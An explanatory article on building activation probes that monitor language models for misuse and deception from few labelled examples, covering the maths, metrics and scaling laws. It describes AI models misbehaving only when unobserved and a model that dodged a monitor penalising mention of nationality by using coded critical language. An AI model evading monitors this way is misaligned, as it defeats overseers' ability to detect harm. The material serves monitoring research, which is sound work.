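# Training probes for rare concepts from very few labeled examples

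## What is an activation probe, and why are examples of some concepts so scarce?

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state, as the model processes a text, to score whether a concept is present. The concept might be a request for help with a cyberattack, or a statement that the model makes while representing it as false. Developers use probes to monitor their models' inputs and outputs. To train a probe, they need texts labelled as positive examples, which contain the concept, or negative examples, which don't. Negative examples are usually easy to find, but positive ones are hard to find for several of the concepts that matter most to safety, and a developer may have only three or ten that somebody has checked.

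### From a text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly by using information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so by the middle of the stack the vector for "bank" can also encode whether the text so far is about rivers or money. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, each activation has 3,584 entries. A 500-token text produces 500 activations at each layer, and many probes read only one layer, often near the middle.

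The simplest kind is the linear probe, which computes

score = w · a + b

where *a* is the activation, *w* a list of weights of the same length and *b* a constant. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds *b*. With three entries instead of thousands, a = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3 give 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A threshold turns the score into a decision: above it the monitor raises an alarm.

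To train the probe, a researcher runs the labelled texts through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts *w* and *b* until positive examples score high and negative ones low. The standard method is logistic regression. The language model stays frozen, so a linear probe can only pick up a distinction already present in the model's activations.

The formula gives one score per token, but a monitor needs one score for the whole text. Pooling combines the token scores into one. Mean pooling averages them. (For a linear probe, averaging the activations first gives the same result.) Last-token pooling uses only the final token, by which point the model has processed the rest of the text, and max pooling takes the highest score anywhere in the text. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains a ten-token request for malware, and those ten tokens score 5 while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.94,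 which suggests a harmless document, while the maximum is 5. But max pooling also lets a single odd token in a long, harmless document trigger a false alarm. Compromises include averaging over short windows and taking the highest average, or using an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and moved to designs that take a maximum.

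### Why developers use probes as monitors

The obvious alternative to a probe is a second language model that classifies every conversation. If the second model is about as capable as the first, this can double the cost of running the service. A probe avoids nearly all of the added cost because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed to write its reply. The probe itself adds only a few thousand multiplications per token.

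The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built to detect cyber misuse made about as few errors as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google DeepMind has since put such probes into its public Gemini service. The two kinds of monitor can also be combined, with the probe classifying the clear cases and a language model reading the doubtful ones. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, this combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, though the language model read fewer than 10 percent of the texts.

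Running a probe takes little compute, but making one takes more work. A probe fits the activations of one model, so each new model needs its own, as Wu and Wei (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. An ordinary probe also needs examples, whereas a language model can start from a written description of what to look for.

### Two ways to measure a probe

Researchers mostly report two numbers. The first is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second is recall at a fixed false positive rate. Researchers set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flags a stated share of the negative examples, often 1 percent, then measure the share of positive examples it correctly flags.

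Ten texts are enough to show how the two can disagree. Five are positive and five negative, and a probe gives them these scores:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | pos. | neg. | pos. | pos. | pos. | neg. | pos. | neg. | neg. | neg. |

There are 25 ways to pair a positive text with a negative one. The positive text scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. If the monitor must raise no false alarms, the threshold must be above 0.85, and the probe catches one positive text in five. If one false alarm among the five negative texts is acceptable, the threshold can drop to just above 0.40, and recall rises to four in five. A single high-scoring negative text causes this difference in recall, but it lowers the AUROC much less.

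For a monitor, the second number usually matters more, because harmful texts are a small part of the traffic. If a service has a million conversations a day and ten are harmful, a monitor with a 1 percent false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and catch at most ten cases. A probe can have a respectable AUROC but modest recall. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) rivalled mid-sized language models on AUROC but caught only 43 percent of its targets at a 1 percent false positive rate.

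### Why positive examples run short

Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests or answer honestly, which also removes the examples that a probe for the opposite behaviour would learn from. A more worrying possible cause of scarcity is that the model still behaves badly, but only on rare occasions when its input suggests that nobody will notice. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) gives both causes and treats the second as the one to prepare for.

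Labelling is also difficult, because a transcript that looks like a positive example may not be one. This is a serious obstacle for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which the text alone does not establish. In one of their cases, other researchers had trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Its summaries would read the same whether this was planned concealment or an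 unplanned habit produced by training.

Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model's false statement is a lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suspect that the instruction had changed the model's beliefs about itself, in which case its false statements were honest. With personas from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. It is unclear whether a lie told in character should count as deception, and many existing datasets consist of such lies.

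To decide cases like these, a researcher has to vary the prompt and see how the behaviour changes, so one label can require a small investigation. If a model writes out its reasoning and states an intent to deceive there, the label is generally clear. But if all the positive examples are chosen this way, they all contain open talk of deceiving, and a probe trained on them may detect the talk and miss deception that the model never spells out.

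This argument is weaker for concepts that describe the request, such as whether a prompt asks for working malware, because they don't depend on what the model believes. But these concepts can still be hard to label. Harmful cybersecurity requests look very much like the everyday work of people who defend networks, as Kramár and colleagues note, and telling them apart can require expertise. A convincing positive example about chemical or biological weapons may itself be a usable instruction, so organisations that hold such text have good reason to restrict who sees it. Few of the people with access will also be free to label thousands of examples.

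None of these causes limits the supply of negative examples, since ordinary traffic provides plenty. A researcher therefore typically has a handful of positive examples and thousands of negative ones. The thousands of negatives show where the negative class lies in activation space, including the directions in which harmless texts vary, so nearly all the uncertainty is about the positive class. With only five examples of each class, the researcher would know little about where either lies. Much of the research on probes with little data shrinks both classes together, so its results do not carry over directly.

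### Scarce labels and weak representations

A probe can also fail because the model does not represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can read. If positive and negative texts produce activations that overlap in every direction, no choice of *w* will separate them, and more examples only help estimate the best of these poor directions more precisely. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones with up to a million labels. Even with a million, the error (1 − AUROC) was 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters and 0.056 for one with 72 billion.

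A model may represent a concept weakly because the concept was rare in its training text, and a concept with few labelled examples may also be rare there. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They counted how often the two terms appeared together in the training text and tested how well a single linear map could approximate the model's computation of the answer. The two measures correlated at 0.82. Relations were almost perfectly linear once their terms had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, an open model, and about 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. This correlation does not show that frequency is the cause, but Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide controlled evidence in *Why Larger Models Learn More*.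 They inserted invented tasks into the training text of OLMo models at set rates, and found that a task's features were more clearly represented when the task was more common and when the model was larger. In small models, updates from common material overwrote what the model had learned from one example of a rare task before the next example appeared. Frequency may not be the only factor. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, measured how readily the subject alone evokes the answer inside a newer OLMo model, before the prompt has named any relation. Across 28 relations, this measure correlated at 0.74 with how well a linear map reproduced the model's answers.

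Most of this evidence concerns facts or invented puzzles, and it is unclear how far it extends to concepts like deception. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested toxicity directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate, averaged over the parts of the model probed, when 4chan supplied a quarter of the training text than when it supplied none. By this measure, the model trained without 4chan text represented toxicity nearly as well. A probe can therefore still detect a subject that was filtered out of the training text, at least when related language remains.

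A weak probe result doesn't by itself show which of the two problems is present, and the labels may also divide the world differently from the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a well-known case involving a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When researchers relabelled the stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent. A model's correct answers about a concept also don't guarantee that it represents the concept as a clear direction. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, yet the linear map that Merullo and colleagues fitted to that relation worked in only 44 percent of cases. The most direct check is to add labelled examples and see whether the score keeps rising,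 but a developer with only five positive examples has no more to add.

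## How can a few examples fix a direction among thousands of dimensions?

A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights, and a developer may have only five positive examples to train it on. Even with five negative examples added, the ten activations span at most ten dimensions. Changing the weight vector *w* in any direction orthogonal to all ten activations leaves the training scores unchanged. Many different probes therefore fit the examples equally well, and the training method determines which one results. Whether that probe works on new texts depends on how widely activations vary within each class compared with the distance between the classes.

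### Why perfect training accuracy proves little

Mark three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, and label each one positive or negative at random. A straight line can always separate the two groups. With four points it can't always do so: if the points form a square and diagonal corners share a label, no line works. In *d* dimensions a flat boundary can reproduce every possible labelling of up to *d* + 1 points, as long as the points have no accidental alignments. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens beyond that number. For *p* points, the share of all labellings that a linear probe can separate perfectly is

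share = 2^(1−p) × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Four points on paper (p = 4, d = 2) give (1 + 3 + 3)/8, or 14 labellings out of 16.

A probe with 3,584 weights and a constant can separate 100 percent of possible labellings for up to 3,585 examples and exactly half at 7,170. The share then drops abruptly to fewer than one in 10,000 at 7,500 examples, according to the approximation for large numbers in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

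With five positive examples and 3,000 negative ones, a linear probe could classify every training text correctly even if the labels were shuffled at random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the concept, and only texts kept out of training can test whether it has.

### Three ways to choose the direction

The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

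w = μ̂₊ − μ̂₋

where μ̂₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ̂₋ that of the negative ones. This is the difference-of-means direction, which some papers call the mass-mean direction. It has no settings to tune apart from the threshold. Its hidden assumption is that each class spreads equally in all directions, like a round cloud. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes it as the special case of a more general method, linear discriminant analysis, in which that assumption holds. With one positive example, μ̂₊ is simply that example's activation, including its topic, length and tone. Contrast pairs, in which two texts differ only in the concept, reduce this problem, because the subtraction cancels whatever the texts share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

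Logistic regression with an L2 penalty looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · aᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The sum is large when examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it. The second part grows with the squared length of *w*, and λ sets how much that matters. Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the two clouds, only that the log-odds of the label change linearly with the activation. But it needs the penalty when the examples are separable. Without one there is no best *w*, since multiplying all the weights of a separating probe by two always lowers the sum.

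The direction also depends on λ, approaching the difference of means as λ becomes very large. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin one, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Researchers normally choose λ by testing several values on spare labelled examples, but with three positives there are none to spare. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore fixed λ at 1 for their main results and reported a sweep over seven orders of magnitude separately. The same λ also has a stronger effect on a probe when the activations are small. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* first rescales every entry to mean 0 and variance 1, then uses λ = 10.

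Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for the shape of the clouds:

w = Σ̂_α⁻¹(μ̂₊ − μ̂₋), with Σ̂_α = (1 − α)Σ̂ + αvI

Here Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix, which records how much activations vary within a class in each direction and which entries vary together. *I* is the identity matrix, *v* is the average variance of an entry, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight on directions where harmless variation is large. The method assumes that both classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, though not necessarily round.

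A covariance matrix for 3,584 entries has about 6.4 million distinct numbers, and ten examples can't estimate them. In most directions ten examples show no variation at all, so Σ̂ has no inverse. Mixing in the term αvI, known as shrinkage, solves this by pulling the estimate towards a round cloud. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) adds a correction of only one millionth to the covariance. With ten examples, a correction that small would multiply any difference between the averages by a million wherever the examples happen not to vary within their classes. A developer with few examples of both classes needs α close to 1, and at α = 1 the method is the difference of means again. (Plentiful negative examples can supply much of the covariance estimate.)

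So with very few examples, heavy regularisation makes all three methods behave alike. Their differences matter more as data accumulate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can separate classes better when the direction between their averages isn't the best one for separating them. But *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites a finding by Marks and Tegmark that the difference of means generalises better to test texts from a different source.

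### How accurate the difference of means can be

In the simplest case, we can calculate how well a probe trained on a few examples should do. Suppose each class is a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of *d* directions, and the true class means are δ apart. The probe's weights are the difference between the averages of n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples.

The average of the n₊ positive examples differs from the true mean by a random error with variance 1/n₊ in every direction, and the average of the n₋ negative examples has an error with variance 1/n₋. The weights *w* are therefore the true difference plus noise of variance k = 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ in each direction. The true difference contributes δ² to the squared length of *w*, and the noise contributes about *k* from each of the *d* directions, so the length of *w* is about √(δ² + dk).

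Now let the probe score new texts. Positive texts score about δ² higher on average than negative ones, because the noise in *w* mostly points away from the true difference and adds little to the gap. But the noise does make scores vary. Within a class, the standard deviation of the scores equals the length of *w*. The gap in units of that standard deviation is

s = δ² / √(δ² + d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

To get the AUROC, take one positive and one negative text at random. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation √2 times larger than that of a single score, so the probability that the positive text scores higher is

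AUROC ≈ Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The result is approximate because it replaces two random quantities, the gap and the length of *w*, with their typical values.

Take classes that are very well separated, with δ = 6. If somebody gave the developer the true direction, *s* would be 6 and the AUROC would be above 0.9999. The table shows what the formula gives when the direction has to come from examples:

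| Dimensions | Examples per class | Angle between estimated and true direction | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 86° | 0.61 | 3% |
| 4,096 | 10 | 78° | 0.81 | 14% |
| 4,096 | 100 | 56° | 0.99 | 84% |
| 50 | 1 | 59° | 0.99 | 78% |

These figures illustrate the formula and were not measured on any model. With 4,096 noisy dimensions, a probe trained on ten examples of each class has a respectable AUROC but would be a poor monitor. With 50 noisy dimensions, one example of each class works almost as well as a hundred do with 4,096. Unlimited negative examples would remove the 1/n₋ term but not the 1/n₊ term.

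When noise dominates, *s* is roughly proportional to δ² and to the square root of the number of examples. A representation that doubles δ, the distance between the classes, therefore increases *s* about as much as using 16 times as many labeled examples.

The table shows that a probe can score well even when its direction is far from the true one. At 100 examples per class, the estimated direction is 56 degrees off, yet the AUROC is 0.99. The probe still works because the errors in *w* are spread over thousands of directions, and their small contributions to a new text's score mostly cancel out. Two probes trained on separate samples of that size would both be excellent, even though the cosine similarity between their directions would be only about 0.31 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular).

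Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, observed a similar gap in real models. They used pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, split the topics into two halves, and compared the difference-of-means directions from each half. In English the similarity was between 0.74 and 0.87, depending on the model. For Yoruba in one Gemma 4 model it was 0.10, although a logistic probe at the same layer classified 62.5 percent of messages correctly, against 50 percent by chance. The difference of means gave more similar directions than logistic regression in all 23 comparisons, with about 30 pairs in each half. But similar directions may both capture something other than the intended concept. In one case where the directions from the two halves matched almost perfectly, the direction was nearly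 identical to one that separated long sentences from short ones.

If *d* keeps growing while δ and the number of examples stay fixed, *s* falls towards zero and the AUROC towards 0.5. In *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, Fan and Fan established this kind of failure for almost all linear classifiers. They applied their work to classifying tumours from gene activity, where most genes carry no information about the tumour. Each uninformative gene still adds some error to the estimated class means, and together these errors can make a classifier no better than guessing. To avoid this, they selected the informative features first.

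### Counting the dimensions that matter

The difference between 4,096 dimensions and 50 is important because activations don't vary equally in all directions. The effective dimension is the number of directions over which they vary appreciably. A common measure is the participation ratio. If λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal direction (the principal directions are perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the data vary along them), then

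D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes *D* as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. *D* equals *d* when all *d* directions have equal variance, and 1 when one direction has all the variance.

Measured values for language models are usually far below the number of entries in the vector, but they vary widely. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports participation ratios from about 3 to 65, depending on the prompts and the part of the activation space, and the ratios don't tend to grow in wider models. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts directions above a fixed cut-off and finds 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in a Llama model and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model. However, these counts come from 200 prompts, and 200 activations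 can't vary in more than 200 directions, so the true numbers may be higher.

Different measures of dimensionality can disagree widely even at the same layer of one model. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports a participation ratio of 19 at the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, but it took 723 directions to account for 90 percent of the variance. This is because a few large directions dominate the ratio, while hundreds of small ones make up much of the total variance. At the middle layer, where many probes operate, the ratio was 1.02, and a single direction held at least 99 percent of the variance.

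A low participation ratio does not guarantee that a few examples will be enough. In the AUROC formula, 50 dimensions were better than 4,096 because the other 4,046 no longer contributed noise, so total noise fell. When variances differ between directions, the noise term *dk* becomes *k*Σλᵢ², which is *k* times the squared total variance divided by the participation ratio *D*. If the total variance stays at 4,096 but is concentrated in 50 directions, the AUROC with one example of each class drops to 0.51. Concentrating the same amount of noise in fewer directions hurts because the random deviations of a training text and a new text then often fall along the same direction.

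At a layer like Qwen's middle one, a raw difference of means from a few examples could mostly reflect where those examples fell along the dominant direction. Rescaling the entries or correcting for the covariance reduces this risk. Training the probe on only the directions with the most variance may discard the concept. In GPT-2 small, an older model, two directions carry 90 percent of the variance at the final layer. Quemy found that removing the variation along them barely affected the model's predictions, so most of the information the model used was in other directions.

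### A geometric theory of learning from few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a more general theory that doesn't require round clouds or classes of equal size. They studied how a brain or an image-recognition network could learn a new kind of object from a few pictures. They froze ResNet50, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and tested it on pairs from 1,000 other kinds, such as coatis and numbats. For each pair, they averaged the activations from a few pictures of each kind and assigned new pictures to the kind with the nearer average. This rule is a linear probe with difference-of-means weights and a threshold halfway between the averages.

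Accuracy was 92.0 percent with one picture of each kind and 98.6 percent with five. The same procedure reached only about 50 to 65 percent with an untrained network, so the high accuracy depended on what the network had learned from other objects.

Their theory approximates each class as an ellipsoid, a stretched and possibly flattened ball. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, explain why such a simple shape is enough: the rule uses only the class averages, so the detailed outline of each class hardly affects it. For *m* training examples per class, the predicted error on new examples of class *a*, when the alternative is class *b*, is 1 − Φ(SNR), where the signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

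SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(mD_a) + O_b/m + O_a)

The formula contains four geometric properties:

- The signal *S* is the squared distance between the two class centres divided by R_a², the overall spread of class *a*. Larger values mean fewer errors.
- The bias, R_b²/R_a² − 1, compares the sizes of the classes. The average of a few examples from the wider class tends to land further from its true centre, so new members of that class may end up closer to the other average. For one pair of flowers, accuracy was 87 percent on one kind and 44 percent on the other.
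- The dimension D_a is the participation ratio within class *a*. Its noise term shrinks as either *m* or D_a grows.
- The overlaps O_a and O_b measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres. A class that stretches towards its neighbour is harder to tell apart from it.

Suppose both classes have the same size, S is 0.5, the overlaps are 0.01, and *D* is 35, about the value Sorscher and colleagues estimated for ResNet50. The predicted error is then 13 percent with one example per class, 3 percent with five, and 0.6 percent with unlimited examples. If *D* were 5 instead, the predicted error with one example per class would be 30 percent.

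More dimensions help in this theory but hurt in the AUROC table, because the two calculations hold different things constant. Sorscher and colleagues divide by the total spread, so a higher *D* means the same spread over more directions. In the table, each extra direction added noise. To estimate how many examples are needed, a developer therefore has to consider the dimension together with the total spread and the distance between the centres.

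With unlimited examples, the dimension term and O_b/m disappear, but O_a remains because the difference of means doesn't account for the class's spread towards its neighbour. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis can account for it by tilting the boundary, but they need enough examples to do so. In the image experiments, nearest-average and maximum-margin classifiers were about equally accurate up to roughly eight examples per class, after which the maximum-margin classifier was better. L2-penalised logistic regression approaches these two classifiers at the extremes of λ, so the choice of λ may matter little for the first handful of examples, at least in networks like these.

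The theory also predicted errors well for recordings from macaque visual cortex, where five examples gave 84 percent accuracy on a different set of objects. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) used the same geometric properties to compare brain regions and network layers. Differences in accuracy came from the distance between class centres in human visual cortex, but from dimension in most network layers. Brains and networks can therefore reach good accuracy from few examples in different ways, and language models may not work like either.

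### Where language-model activations break the assumptions

Each animal pair consists of two clearly defined classes. A safety probe has to separate one narrow concept from the much wider class of everything else in ordinary traffic. The theory predicts that this mismatch causes a bias when the threshold lies halfway between the class averages. The bias only shifts the threshold, so a developer with plenty of negative examples can set the threshold from those examples' scores instead. AUROC isn't affected because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

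Shared noise is a more serious difference. Kishida's derivation in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* includes a further noise term, omitted from the short formula, for directions in which both classes vary. This term was small for images of objects. But harmful and harmless requests both vary in topic, length, language and politeness, so they probably vary along many of the same directions. If two classes have identical covariances, this term is as large as the dimension term, so the two together are twice the dimension term alone.

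Both calculations treat the examples as independent draws from the class. Five rewordings of one malware request are closer to one draw than to five, and averaging examples of only one kind of deception may give a poor estimate of the centre for deception in general. The calculations also assume that new texts come from the same source as the training texts. If all the positive examples share a writing style that the negative examples lack, that style counts towards δ or *S*. The predicted AUROC is then high, and a test on texts from the same source would confirm it, but the probe might still fail on positive texts in another style.

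Finally, the developer doesn't know δ and can't estimate it reliably from a few examples. In the illustration with 4,096 dimensions and one example of each class, the two examples would be about 91 standard deviations apart, almost entirely because of noise, although the true means are only 6 apart. Subtracting the expected noise from the squared distance gives an estimate of δ² that is right on average, at 36, but typically misses by about 180 in either direction. Even with ten examples per class, the typical error is about 19, so the developer can't use the formula to predict whether ten will be enough.

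## How many labelled examples do probes need in practice?

Researchers can measure how many examples a probe needs by choosing concepts with plentiful labels, training probes on increasing numbers of those labels, and tracking how quickly the error falls. Wu and Wei did this with between 32 and a million labels, on 20 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With 32 labels, their main probe was usually close to chance at telling true statements from false ones. It needed between just over 100 and about 8,000 labels, depending on the model, to make half of its eventual improvement on this task. Other researchers, however, report good probes from a few dozen examples. Differences in the texts, models and probes explain much of this disagreement.

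### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Wu and Wei built six datasets, each with more than a million examples arranged in minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

Their Truth dataset uses facts from Wikidata5M, a large public database. One true example is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army. The false version replaces the army with the Marine Corps, which is the correct answer for someone else in the database. The facts cover 37 relations, such as birthplaces and political parties, and each relation has one sentence template. The training and test sets contain different relations, so a probe can't succeed just by learning what true statements about birthplaces look like.

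In the Sycophancy dataset, a user makes one of these claims and the assistant agrees, using the same words whether the claim is true or false. Agreeing with a false claim counts as a positive example. The Policy violation dataset includes each piece of content twice, once with a policy clause it breaks and once with a clause it doesn't.

For the General harm dataset, Claude rewrote harmful requests from public collections in the style of a real user and wrote a similar but harmless request to pair with each one. For instance, a request about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes is paired with one about stage money. The Jailbreak dataset puts both requests from a pair inside the same text designed to make a model comply, such as a role-play persona, or encodes both with the same cipher. The Prompt injection dataset hides them in material that an AI agent might read, such as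 an email or a web page.

Minimal pairs reduce surface cues but don't eliminate them. While Claude was writing the General harm pairs, software tracked words that kept appearing on only one side, and a later pass edited many of the pairs with this imbalance. Afterward, out of roughly 523,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful text still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless text by 7,377. In Truth, a false statement about someone's given name is often easy to spot because the name doesn't match the full name earlier in the sentence. A classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the given-name relation.

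Wu and Wei trained two kinds of linear probe. The last-token probe reads one layer at the end of the prompt. The all-layer probe, which comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), scores every token using all the layers, smooths the scores and takes the maximum. On Qwen2.5-7B, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584. Each dataset has a test set of 36,000 examples, half of them positive, and each result is an average over three random draws of training examples.

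### A law for model size and a law for labels

The error E is again 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5. With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe on Truth falls steadily as the model grows:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, *A* is the error at one billion parameters, and α sets how steeply the error falls as *N* grows. For the seven Qwen2.5 models, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86.

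This size law gives the floor, the error that a probe on a given model approaches as labels accumulate. A second law describes how quickly it gets there:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

*D* is the number of labelled examples, positive and negative together. The term 0.5 − E(N) is the distance from chance to the floor, and the fraction B / (B + D√N) is the share of that distance left to cover. The fraction is 1 with no labels and one half when D√N equals *B*, and it approaches 0 as *D* grows. *B* is the same for all model sizes, and is 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on Truth. Because of the square root, a model with four times as many parameters needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance.

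The laws are fitted to data, not derived from the geometry of activations. Wu and Wei compared six standard shapes for learning curves, and this one fitted best among the four with one adjustable constant per model. They then fitted each model's halfway point separately and found that it fell roughly with the square root of model size.

For the 72-billion-parameter model, the error floor is 0.15 × 72^(−0.22), or about 0.059, which is 0.441 below chance. With 32 labels, D√N is 32 × 8.49, or about 272, so the fraction of that gap remaining is 3,400 / 3,672, or 0.926. The predicted error is 0.059 + 0.441 × 0.926, or about 0.47, barely better than guessing. With 1,000 labels, the remaining fraction drops to 0.286 and the predicted error to about 0.18.

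The same calculation for three of the Qwen2.5 models gives these errors:

| Labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

With 32 labels, model size makes almost no difference to the predicted error. With 1,000, it makes a large difference, because the largest model's error has already fallen much of the way to the error floor, while the smallest model's has barely fallen. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw a similar, uneven advantage for larger models when they trained spam probes on a few positive examples.

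### How well the laws fit

The label law has a root-mean-square error of 0.030 on the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements and a maximum error of 0.115. One reason for the error is that the models don't improve in strict order of size. In separate fits for each model, covering half the distance took about 8,200 labels at 0.5B, 980 at 3B, 2,100 at 7B, 1,400 at 32B and 240 at 72B. With the shared constant, the law predicts the halfway point at about 4,900 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest.

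The law therefore overestimates the error of the 72B model, predicting 0.21 at about 790 labels when the measured error was 0.15. It underestimates the error of the 32B model, which was still 0.20 at about 4,700 labels, compared with a prediction of 0.12.

Qwen2.5 also requires the most labels of the five model families in the study. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the halfway point on Truth is about 1,200 labels in Qwen2.5, 1,000 in OLMo-3, 510 in Ministral-3, 440 in Gemma-4 and 140 in Qwen3.5.

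The near-chance result at 32 labels also depends on the probe. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's, which suggests that the last-token probe reached roughly 0.8.

The task makes an even larger difference. This table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed on two Qwen2.5 models, read from the measured curves:

| Task | 7B, AUROC 0.80 | 7B, AUROC 0.90 | 72B, AUROC 0.80 | 72B, AUROC 0.90 |
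|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 96 | 920 | 32 or fewer | 120 |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 8,200 | 34 | 1,300 |
| Sycophancy | 870 | 3,000 | 280 | 780 |
| Truth | 6,200 | not reached | 480 | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 5,000 | not reached | 540 | 20,000 |
| Policy violation | 2,600 | 220,000 | 1,100 | 88,000 |

On General harm, a probe on the 72B model reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.85 with 32 labels, even though the harmful and harmless requests share most of their words. So a few dozen examples can give a useful start on a minimal-pair dataset. Further improvement takes many more labels. On the 7B model, going from 0.80 to 0.90 on General harm took about ten times as many labels, and reaching 0.95 took about twenty times as many again.

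These differences limit how useful the laws are to a developer working on a rare concept. The constant *B* ranges from 111 to about 3,400 across the six tasks, so on a 72B model the halfway point could be anywhere from about 13 to 400 labels. To find *B* for their concept, the developer would have to train probes on many labelled examples, which they don't have.

Wu and Wei fit the laws on the smaller models of a family and use them to predict the error on the next larger model. At the largest number of labels, 72 percent of predictions fell within 0.02 of the measured error. Over entire learning curves, from 32 labels up, only 47 percent did.

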